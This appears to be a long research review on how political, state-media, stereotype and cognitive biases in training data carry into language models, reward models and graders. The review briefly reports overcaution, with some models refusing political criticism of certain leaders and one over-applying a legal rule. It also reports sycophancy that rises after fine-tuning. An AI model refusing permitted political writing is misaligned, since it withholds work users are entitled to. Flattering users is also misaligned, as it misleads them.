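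In small languages, state media can supply a large share of the text on the web. Li and colleagues found that it accounted for 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian in the crawl they studied. A high share doesn't necessarily mean a slant towards the government. State media also supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those pages came from outlets with editorial independence.

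State media accounted for only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025. Li and colleagues estimate that outlets under government editorial control produced 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump comes from editorially independent outlets blocking web crawlers, which raises the government-controlled share even if no government publishes more. These estimates apply the outlets' 2025 classifications to every year. Using the 2022 classifications instead gives a rise from 33% to 82%.

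Institutions other than propaganda offices can also influence a model's answers. Waight and colleagues studied how models handle national vaccine schedules, using 41 schedules from more than 59 countries, and saw signs of the same mechanism. They expect an institution to have most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country.

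### Slants that don't come from training text

State media can also affect a model's answers without the model being trained on it. Many chatbots now search for documents and read them before they reply. Li and colleagues imitated this with four models, asking which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When the models first read one country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments aim at foreign readers. The models were from 2024, and the researchers haven't repeated the test on newer ones. Even so, anyone who audits a chatbot with web search switched on could mistake a slant in the search results for one in the training data.

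Rules about what a model may write can produce a slant too. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models for political material criticising leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced every protest flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles, and refused every one against Xi Jinping.

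The reasoning that some models wrote out suggests a cause other than Chinese state media in the training data, which someone who saw only those flyers might blame. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it nearly always cited criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch, even though the requests came from Australia. It seems to have applied a rule about legality too widely. Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused nothing. The two models probably share much of their pretraining data, so the difference more likely comes from later training or settings, although Google has not explained it.

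### Left and right in English text

Party politics in English is harder to trace than Chinese propaganda, because writers on the left or the right don't work from a common script. Ceron and colleagues had language models classify the texts instead, and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training set they sampled. The true imbalance may be larger than they reported, since the classifiers missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news. A separate check, based on the known leanings of news outlets, showed the same imbalance in three of the pretraining sets.

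Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models take the same positions as their data. They chose eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, and gave each dataset a stance on each issue:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

Here S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 75 documents support the policy and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5.

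To get a matching score for the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. A model may answer this kind of questionnaire differently after small changes to the prompt, for example if it offers "disagree or agree" instead of "agree or disagree". *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* also describes this problem. So the researchers presented each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

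The stances of data and models correlated at 0.88 on average. These are the main comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Compared with | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Main pretraining data | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
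| Falcon 2 | Pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | Pretraining data | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues call most of these intervals tight, but an interval from 0.46 to 0.98 is wide, and each correlation rests on only eight points, one per policy issue. The average also depends heavily on one family of models, since five of the seven comparisons behind it involve versions of OLMo 3. Weighting the three families equally lowers the average to about 0.82. All the models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion weights.

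A more basic difficulty is that the datasets all resemble each other. The stances of the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at a with its own data, and those data correlate at b with a set the model never saw, then the model's correlation with the unseen set has to be at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a at 0.92 and b at 0.96, that comes to 0.77. So a model's answers would appear to follow a dataset that wasn't used to train it. The high correlations fit the idea that models' political leanings come from their training data, but they can't show that a particular model's leaning came from its own data. Researchers would need datasets with different political leanings to show that.

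Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a model's slant is. If post-training doubled or halved the strength of all a model's stances, their correlation with the data would stay the same. A correlation above 0.9 at each stage therefore shows that the model's positions keep the same pattern across the issues, but not whether its slant has grown or shrunk.

OLMo 3's politics could come partly from its post-training data, even though political documents are only a small part of that data. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The stance in the fine-tuning data is also significantly stronger than in the pooled pretraining data on five of the eight issues.

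It is unlikely to be the only source, because the OLMo 3 base model already took the same side as the later versions. Its stances were weaker, and on two issues too weak to distinguish from zero, but base models are bad at answering questionnaires, so some of that weakness may be due to poor measurement. Because pretraining and later training pushed the same way, we can't tell from OLMo 3 whether a slant from pretraining would survive later training that pushed against it, which is the case that matters for the hypothesis about guidelines.

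*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers more issues in a single dataset, examining 15 political topics in C4, a web corpus used to train several of Google's earlier models. C4 leaned clearly left on social questions such as abortion and gay rights but was fairly balanced on economic topics. A single left-right ratio for a whole corpus can therefore hide large differences between subjects.

The link to model answers was weaker here. A summary on the website OwnYourAI gives a correlation with the corpus of 0.56 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B. The Gemma figure is not statistically significant with 15 topics. Llama leaned the same way as the corpus on 13 topics, and Gemma on 12. A weaker link is to be expected, since C4 is at most part of the two models' training data. The study also included a fine-tuning experiment, and concludes that political bias in web text can carry through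 into a model's output.

### What the developers measure

If English training data lean left and models follow their data, finished chatbots should lean left too, and on questionnaires they do. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave eight models the Political Compass, a test that asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with a list of political propositions. All eight scored as economically left and socially liberal. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users also overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

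Developers report much smaller slants. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic, worded to range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

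The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, while charged questions produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, as the company acknowledges. If 1% of responses were about politics (an invented figure), an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in a hundred was biased.

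Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether each model put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

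Anthropic graded its competitors with its own model, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Their largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because the Claude models had a system prompt asking for political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

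Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is, and Hall and his co-authors got many models to take a more neutral stance with a small change to the prompt. So written instructions in the prompt, at least, do affect political writing. Anthropic also rewards its models during training for traits such as answering so that nobody could tell whether they are liberal or conservative. But neither company has published its base models' scores on these tests, so we can't tell how much slant there was to remove.

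Independent evidence from Sweden supports this. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues before the country's 2026 election. The researchers compared the texts with the parties' own positions and found that no party benefited. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception and deviated strongly on migration, crime and gender. All six developers use web data for training, so such a difference probably comes more from what each company wants its model to write than from the data.

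The discussion around *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of a Washington Post test, raises the question of whether a model with a perfectly central score is consistently centrist or holds views on both sides that cancel out. The difference matters to someone who asks about a single issue, because the second kind of model could give a slanted answer.

The same kind of model can lean left on a questionnaire and write balanced essays, probably in large part because the formats differ. An essay can set out both sides, as the developers' guidelines call for, but the Political Compass allows only "agree" or "disagree", so a model can't give a balanced answer even if it otherwise would. The lean on the Political Compass fits poorly with the weak form of the hypothesis, in which guidelines work whenever a question is openly about a sensitive subject, because few questions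 are more openly political. It fits better with the idea that guidelines have taught models how to discuss politics but have had less effect on which side they pick when they have to choose. Most evaluative judgements are closer to the questionnaire, because giving a score or a recommendation means committing to a position.

The language of the questionnaire also affects a model's answers. GPT-4.1-mini's economic score, on a scale from −1 to 1, shifted by 0.26 when Löhr and colleagues told it in English to answer as a Czech speaker, and by 0.49 when they gave it the test in Czech. OpenAI and Anthropic both concentrated on US politics in their evaluations, so a good result there is little evidence of how a model handles other countries and languages. For example, a model that treats Democrats and Republicans alike in English can still describe China's leaders more warmly in Chinese.

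## Does a bias learned in pretraining survive later training and prompting?

The slant that Waight and colleagues planted in Llama 2 survived a round of ordinary instruction training, but one slant in one model can't show whether biases usually survive. Researchers have disagreed about this since about 2020. Early experiments, on models much smaller than today's, had opposite results, and differences in the data used for later training explain much of the disagreement.

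### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis, the hypothesis that stereotypes a model absorbs in pretraining carry over into its behaviour after someone adapts it to a task. It is broader than the hypothesis about guidelines, because the task can be of any kind, such as sorting biographies or flagging rude comments, and the adaptation need not aim at fairness.

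They tested it on RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words instead of continuing a text. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured bias before fine-tuning by comparing how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" and "he" with each occupation in sentences such as "she is a nurse", and afterwards by comparing how often the classifier recognised the occupation in biographies that had originally used "she" or "he". It recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the pronoun had been "he".

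Across the 28 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.43, which could mean that the bias carried over from pretraining. To test this, Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning it again. They added random noise to its representations of words, used an algorithm to strip out gender associations, and in one version skipped pretraining. The gap for surgeons stayed about the same however strongly they applied the algorithm. The version without pretraining had almost the same pattern across occupations as the normal one, with a correlation of 0.93. That version was trained only on the biographies, so they must have been enough to teach it the pattern.

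A regression analysis supported the same conclusion. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large cut in the pretrained bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Web text and biographies come from the same society, and both describe more male surgeons than female ones. A model can therefore show the same bias before and after fine-tuning because it learned the bias from both sources.

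The second task was to detect toxic comments in just under 130,000 posts from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and pretraining had a clearer effect here than in the first task. The classifier flagged the single word "gay" as toxic. When Steed and colleagues deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained model kept nearly the same pattern of false alarms (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). In a model without pretraining, the same deletion removed the pattern (0.09). This result supports bias transfer, although the paper is usually cited as evidence against it. With nothing about gay people in the fine-tuning data, the classifier apparently relied on what it had learned in pretraining.

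*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated the design with BERT, a similar model, and also found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained bias. In both studies, balancing the numbers of male and female biographies in each occupation barely reduced the bias. Baksi and colleagues then removed 75 words that BERT represented as close to "he" or "she", and the bias shrank in every occupation. So part of the bias that persisted after balancing came from clues to gender still in the biographies.

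An earlier study, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), had already questioned the link between the two kinds of measurement. It used word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. The standard test for bias in embeddings checks, for example, whether male words lie closer to career words than female words do. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased by this test, trained hundreds of models on them to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and measured the bias of those models. The two measures rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most they were unrelated or moved in opposite directions.

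### Experiments in which bias carried over

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a bias correction survives later training. The researchers split a hate-speech dataset in two. They trained RoBERTa on the first half with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black", then on the second half without the penalty. The table gives their results on artificial test sentences about different groups. The score measures how much the model's false-alarm rate varied across those groups, so lower is better.

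| Training | Unevenness of false alarms |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no penalty | 21.5 |
| Both halves, no penalty | 17.7 |
| Both halves, penalty on the first only | 10.0 |
| Second half only, with the penalty | 4.8 |

Much of the correction therefore survived further training that did nothing to maintain it. The benefit was smaller on real posts from the dataset, where the equivalent score fell from 37.4 to 34.3. Jin and colleagues also found that corrections usually carried over to new datasets and tasks, though less reliably when one model was corrected for several biases at once. Their correction came from fine-tuning, not pretraining, so the result also supports the case for guidelines, because it shows that a correction, like a bias, can survive later training.

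Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, studied image classifiers and gave a simple mathematical reason to expect transfer. Take a classifier that multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example x with label y changes the weights w by

w ← w − η · (σ(w·x) − y) · x

Here σ(w·x) is the classifier's predicted probability, so the term in brackets is its error, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of x, so if a feature is zero in every new example, its weight stays the same however long training continues. A classifier that learned to rely on that feature in pretraining therefore still relies on it after fine-tuning.

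Modern networks have many layers that share information, so the argument doesn't hold exactly for them. Salman and colleagues tested what happens in practice by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pretrained a network on the altered collection, then fine-tuned it on other image sets with no yellow squares. After fine-tuning, the network still misclassified test pictures with the square added more often than a network pretrained on clean pictures did. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the network's last layer than when they let every layer change.

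They also tried to remove the bias by putting the square on random pictures in the new data, so that it no longer predicted anything. This worked when they retrained every layer, but did not fully remove the bias when they retrained only the last. In a similar experiment on faces, a network had learned to associate men with old age and women with youth. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women did not remove the association.

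Biases that nobody planted also carried over. Networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet pictures associate a yellow circle with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball category, a yellow circle still skewed their answers. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not sensitive to the circle.

### Why the results differed

Steed and colleagues also tested a model without pretraining, but got the opposite result. Their occupation classifier was still biased, because the biographies it was trained on contained the bias. The CIFAR-10 pictures had nothing to do with tennis balls, so a network trained only on them did not learn the tennis-ball bias.

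This suggests an explanation that fits most of the results. If the new training data contain the same bias, the model learns it from them, so removing it from the pretrained model first has little effect. If the new data don't bear on the bias, the pretrained bias remains, which would explain why deleting every mention of gay people from the toxicity data didn't help. If the new data contradict the bias, training can remove it, as long as enough of the network can change. No one has tested this explanation across all the tasks and models involved.

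The studies also measured bias in incompatible ways, so a low correlation could reflect a poor measure instead of a lack of transfer. They used different kinds of model too, and a result for one kind may not hold for another. Fixed word embeddings, masked language models and image classifiers all differ from the models behind chatbots.

On this account, whether a chatbot keeps a bias from pretraining depends on what its post-training data contain. Instruction data probably include few comparisons of matched applicants, so the bias could easily survive them. But developers also add examples about fairness, which might contradict it.

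### The same measure before and after prompting

People now adapt models mostly by writing a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examines whether a pretrained model's biases carry over when it is adapted this way. The researchers used the same measure of bias throughout, so that differences between measures could not hide a link between a model's bias before and after prompting.

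Their main test uses WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. A made-up example is "The carpenter phoned the secretary because he was running late". The model has to choose whom the pronoun refers to. In half the sentences, such as this one, it could be either person. In the other half only one reading makes sense. For each occupation o, the researchers define selection bias as

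SB(o) = rate at which the model picks o when the pronoun is male − rate at which it picks o when the pronoun is female

A positive figure means the model associates the occupation with men, and a negative figure means it associates the occupation with women. The model's overall score is the average size of these gaps across 40 occupations, ignoring their signs, and the ideal score is 0%.

To score the occupations before prompting, the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to each one as a continuation of the text. To score them after prompting, they asked the question as multiple choice, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Across Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher. The correlation was at least 0.97 when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step.

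They also used a set of questions about other characteristics. The lowest correlations for each were:

| Characteristic | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

For nationality and sexual orientation, then, the pattern before prompting can be a poor guide to the pattern afterwards.

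The "before" models in these figures had already been through instruction training, so the figures show that one finished model has similar biases when tested in two ways. They don't compare a base model with a finished one. Sivakumar and colleagues separately compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral and Falcon. The pattern of biases was almost the same in both versions, with correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The average bias fell slightly after instruction training, from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon.

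Sivakumar and colleagues state that they show correlation and make no claim about cause. They did find that a few attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) were especially biased, and that adjusting those heads partly reduced the bias. This is a first step towards a causal explanation, but it doesn't trace the heads' bias back to the pretraining text.

### How a pattern can survive while the bias halves

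As with OLMo 3's political stances, a high correlation doesn't show whether the bias has kept its strength. The invented figures below show selection bias for four occupations, in percentage points, before prompting and after two possible changes:

| Occupation | Before | Halved | Halved and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | +60 | +30 | −30 |
| Lawyer | +20 | +10 | −10 |
| Teacher | −20 | −10 | +10 |
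| Nurse | −60 | −30 | +30 |
| Average size | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Correlation with "before" | | 1 | −1 |

Halving every gap leaves the correlation at exactly 1, because the correlation measures only whether the model still links the same occupations with the same sex. The average size of the gaps measures how much those links affect its answers.

Llama 3 70B's results are close to the "halved" column. Its average bias was 22.0% before prompting and 9.9% afterwards, with a correlation of 0.94. The bias fell by about half in both ambiguous sentences (38.4% to 17.1%) and clear ones (5.6% to 2.7%). Part of the fall may come from the format, because the multiple-choice version let the model answer "Unknown". That answer picks neither occupation, which tends to narrow the gaps.

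The smaller Llama 3 8B's bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% on clear sentences, which had a right answer, but rose slightly on ambiguous ones, from 46.0% to 48.7%. Most evaluative judgements are more like the ambiguous sentences, since nothing in the material settles the answer.

### What instructions did to the pattern

Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether written instructions could correct gender bias in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group. Asking Llama 3 8B for an answer that promotes gender equality lowered its average bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, while asking it to embrace misogyny raised the figure to 32.8%. In all four models, the pattern of bias under either kind of instruction had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the original pattern. Mackraz and colleagues report only the prompts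 with the largest effects, so the other wordings had smaller effects.

Worked examples had a larger effect. The later study gave Llama 3 8B 100 examples with answers that went against the stereotype, drawn most often from the occupations where the model was most biased. Its average bias fell to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91.

Two other methods changed the pattern itself. In one, the model is asked the question first with neutral placeholders for the gendered words, then with the original words. This cut Llama 3 8B's average bias to 5.7% and the correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher.

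The other method is to state the opposite of the stereotype before the question, for instance that most flautists are men and most drummers are women. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average bias to 9.3% and turned the correlation negative, at −0.47. Stating something irrelevant, such as that all people are alive, had no such effect. Replacing "most" with "all" gave negative correlations in three of the four models but left Falcon's at 0.87.

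Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt consistently prevents bias transfer, which is true of the set as a whole. But they count Llama 3 70B among the failures because its correlation, −0.80, is still strong. A strong negative correlation means the model has reversed the pattern and now links most occupations with the opposite sex. A written instruction caused this reversal, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis about guidelines. Such an instruction is less encouraging as a method, because a developer would have to tell the model something false about each occupation. General appeals to fairness, which are closer to the guidelines developers write, barely changed the result.

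The researchers also suggest that models with stronger reasoning respond better to such prompts, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 3 70B had the best reasoning score of the four and the strongest reversal, but the placeholder method worked much better on the 8B version. All four models are well behind current ones, so better reasoning may matter more now than these results suggest.

### Swapping the instruction data

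Correlations between stages can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* uses an experiment to do this. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks. They then trained each model on both sets, which they call cross-tuning:

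| | Tulu-2 data | Flan data |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-7B** | Usual pairing | Swapped |
| **T5-11B** | Swapped | Usual pairing |

The two models in each row should resemble each other if biases come from pretraining, or the two in each column if biases come from the instruction data.

The researchers tested for 32 cognitive biases, or systematic errors of reasoning. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, and the distance between two models' vectors shows how much their biases differ.

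The researchers then sorted the models into two groups, first by pretrained model and then by instruction data, and checked which grouping fitted better. One measure of fit is the silhouette score. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b is the average distance to models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when the groups overlap.

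| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by pretrained model fitted best, and an algorithm that sorted them without using information about their origins scored no higher. But the score for that grouping, 0.104, was low. Models that shared a pretrained model were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for those that shared instruction data. A more detailed version of the test, which used 6,000 separate scenario scores, gave 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both statistically significant. Pretraining therefore had a stronger influence than instruction data, but most of the variation between models had other causes.

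Chance also affected the bias scores. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averaged over the seeds, the scores correlated with those of the original instruction-trained models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A researcher who compared models using a single training run could easily mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the data.

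OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining text may not be the only cause of the differences between their biases. A second comparison, of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, gave the same result with two models of similar size. The main experiment trained only a small set of added weights, which might have made the models' biases harder to change, but the second comparison used full fine-tuning.

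The term "planted" also needs qualifying, because the base models barely showed some of these biases. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03. After their usual instruction training, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Pretraining seems to have influenced the direction of the bias, but the bias became clear only after later training.

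Sycophancy also appears mainly in later training. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, misleading cues changed 5.3% of answers before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after it, counting only questions the model could otherwise get right.

Results on errors such as framing and anchoring are limited evidence about social bias. The experiment's 32 tests include stereotyping and in-group bias, but the published grouping combines all the tests, so it can't show whether those two follow the general pattern. It is easy to see how text about male engineers could affect a model's view of engineers, but it is unclear what imbalance in training text would cause anchoring. Developers also try to remove social bias, whereas neither instruction set was designed to remove the errors it was tested on. The experiment shows that general-purpose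 instruction data tend to leave a model's biases recognisable, but not that training aimed at a particular bias would fail.

### Stereotypes from the first steps to the finished model

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* measures social stereotypes in more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. The researchers gave each version pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and compared the probabilities it assigned them. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference was strongest for word pairs that occurred together most often in the training text. After this early rise, it changed little, even through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

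The researchers also tested whether the finished models represent stereotypes internally in the same way as the base models. They scrambled the word for the group (such as "Italy"), which weakened the finished model's preference for the stereotype. Then they copied in the internal activity that the unscrambled sentence had produced in the base model, and this restored the preference about as well as the finished model's own activity did. Copying activity from the finished model into the base model also worked. Post-training had evidently left these representations largely intact in the three model families they tested, all with under two billion weights.

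For stereotypes about professions, the strength of the preference rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell slightly in all three models.

This is the most direct evidence that social bias survives post-training, but it concerns the probability a model assigns to a sentence, not how the model answers a question. A post-trained model could still assign a higher probability to the stereotype and yet give ratings that don't reflect it. The paper recommends intervening during pretraining instead of relying on post-training. Its evidence doesn't fully support this, because it tested the post-training these models had received, not the best available method for removing a bias.

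### Which kind of later training

Whether a preference lasts can depend on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to answer survey questions as the majority of Democrats or Republicans did, mixing the two parties' answers in eleven different proportions. They then trained each copy again and looked for the mix of answers that would make it agree equally with both parties.

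With supervised fine-tuning, a mix with 40% to 60% of answers from the other side was enough to offset the bias in every copy, even the most partisan. With direct preference optimisation, an even mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side. The reward formula predicts this difference. Evenly split labels mean equal rewards, which leave the model's original odds of giving each answer unchanged, whereas the ideal end point of supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on those odds.

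Reinforcement learning was less predictable, and for some copies no mix restored the balance. The study's version of it learns by comparing several of the model's own answers to the same question. When a copy nearly always gives the Republican answer, there is almost nothing to compare, which probably explains some of the failures.

A developer could therefore add perfectly balanced preference data and still leave the model biased. However, Liu and colleagues removed preferences that they had trained into the model themselves with a short round of fine-tuning, and a bias absorbed over the whole of pretraining may be harder to remove.

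## Do models that grade text inherit the values of their base model?

Preference data usually shape a chatbot through a reward model, which developers also build from a pretrained language model. If the reward model has its own bias from pretraining, that bias becomes part of the correction to the chatbot, even though the reward formula treats the reward as an external adjustment to the starting model's odds. The same problem arises with automated graders, which are language models that people use to mark essays, compare chatbots' answers or check answers against a safety rule.

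To make a reward model, developers typically take an instruction-trained model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train it on pairs of responses, adjusting its scores to fit which response people preferred. Where the pairs contain little information about a subject, the scores depend more on what the model had already learned.

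### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues looked for inherited values in ten public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

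For the larger comparison, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the full vocabulary for all of them would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to code texts for values. One dictionary covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). On the "best" questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the "worst" questions, as it should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

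The Llama models favour agency only in comparison with the Gemma models. Their ten highest-scoring answers averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words.

The second dictionary covers moral terms, and its results are harder to interpret. The Llama models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher. But both differences appeared on the "worst" questions as well as the "best" ones, so the models may just favour those words whatever the question.

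Christian and colleagues then looked for the agency–communion split at an earlier stage of training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each gave to 82 nouns as answers. The split appeared in both the instruction-trained and the pretrained versions, so it existed before any preference training.

They also used the reward formula in reverse, to work out what reward would turn one model into another. For a word y with probability p(y) in Gemma and q(y) in Llama, that reward depends on log q(y) − log p(y). On its own this difference gives huge values to junk words that neither model would ever choose, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

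score(y) = ½ · [p(y) + q(y)] · [log q(y) − log p(y)]

If Gemma answered "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 10% (invented figures), the score would be −0.63. A word with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama differs by a much larger ratio between the models, but its score is almost zero. Across all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" always had one of the two lowest scores of any token. The gap mostly grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models.

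### How much preference data closes the gap

Public reward models differ in both training and base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and gave both the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. It narrowed as Gemma raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and Llama raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

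The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers tried 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, and concluded that it takes about 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma. Its gap didn't narrow on the Skywork data, and it remained after the largest amount of training.

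Two public reward models, built by other developers on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But the developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much data ordinary training would need to remove such differences.

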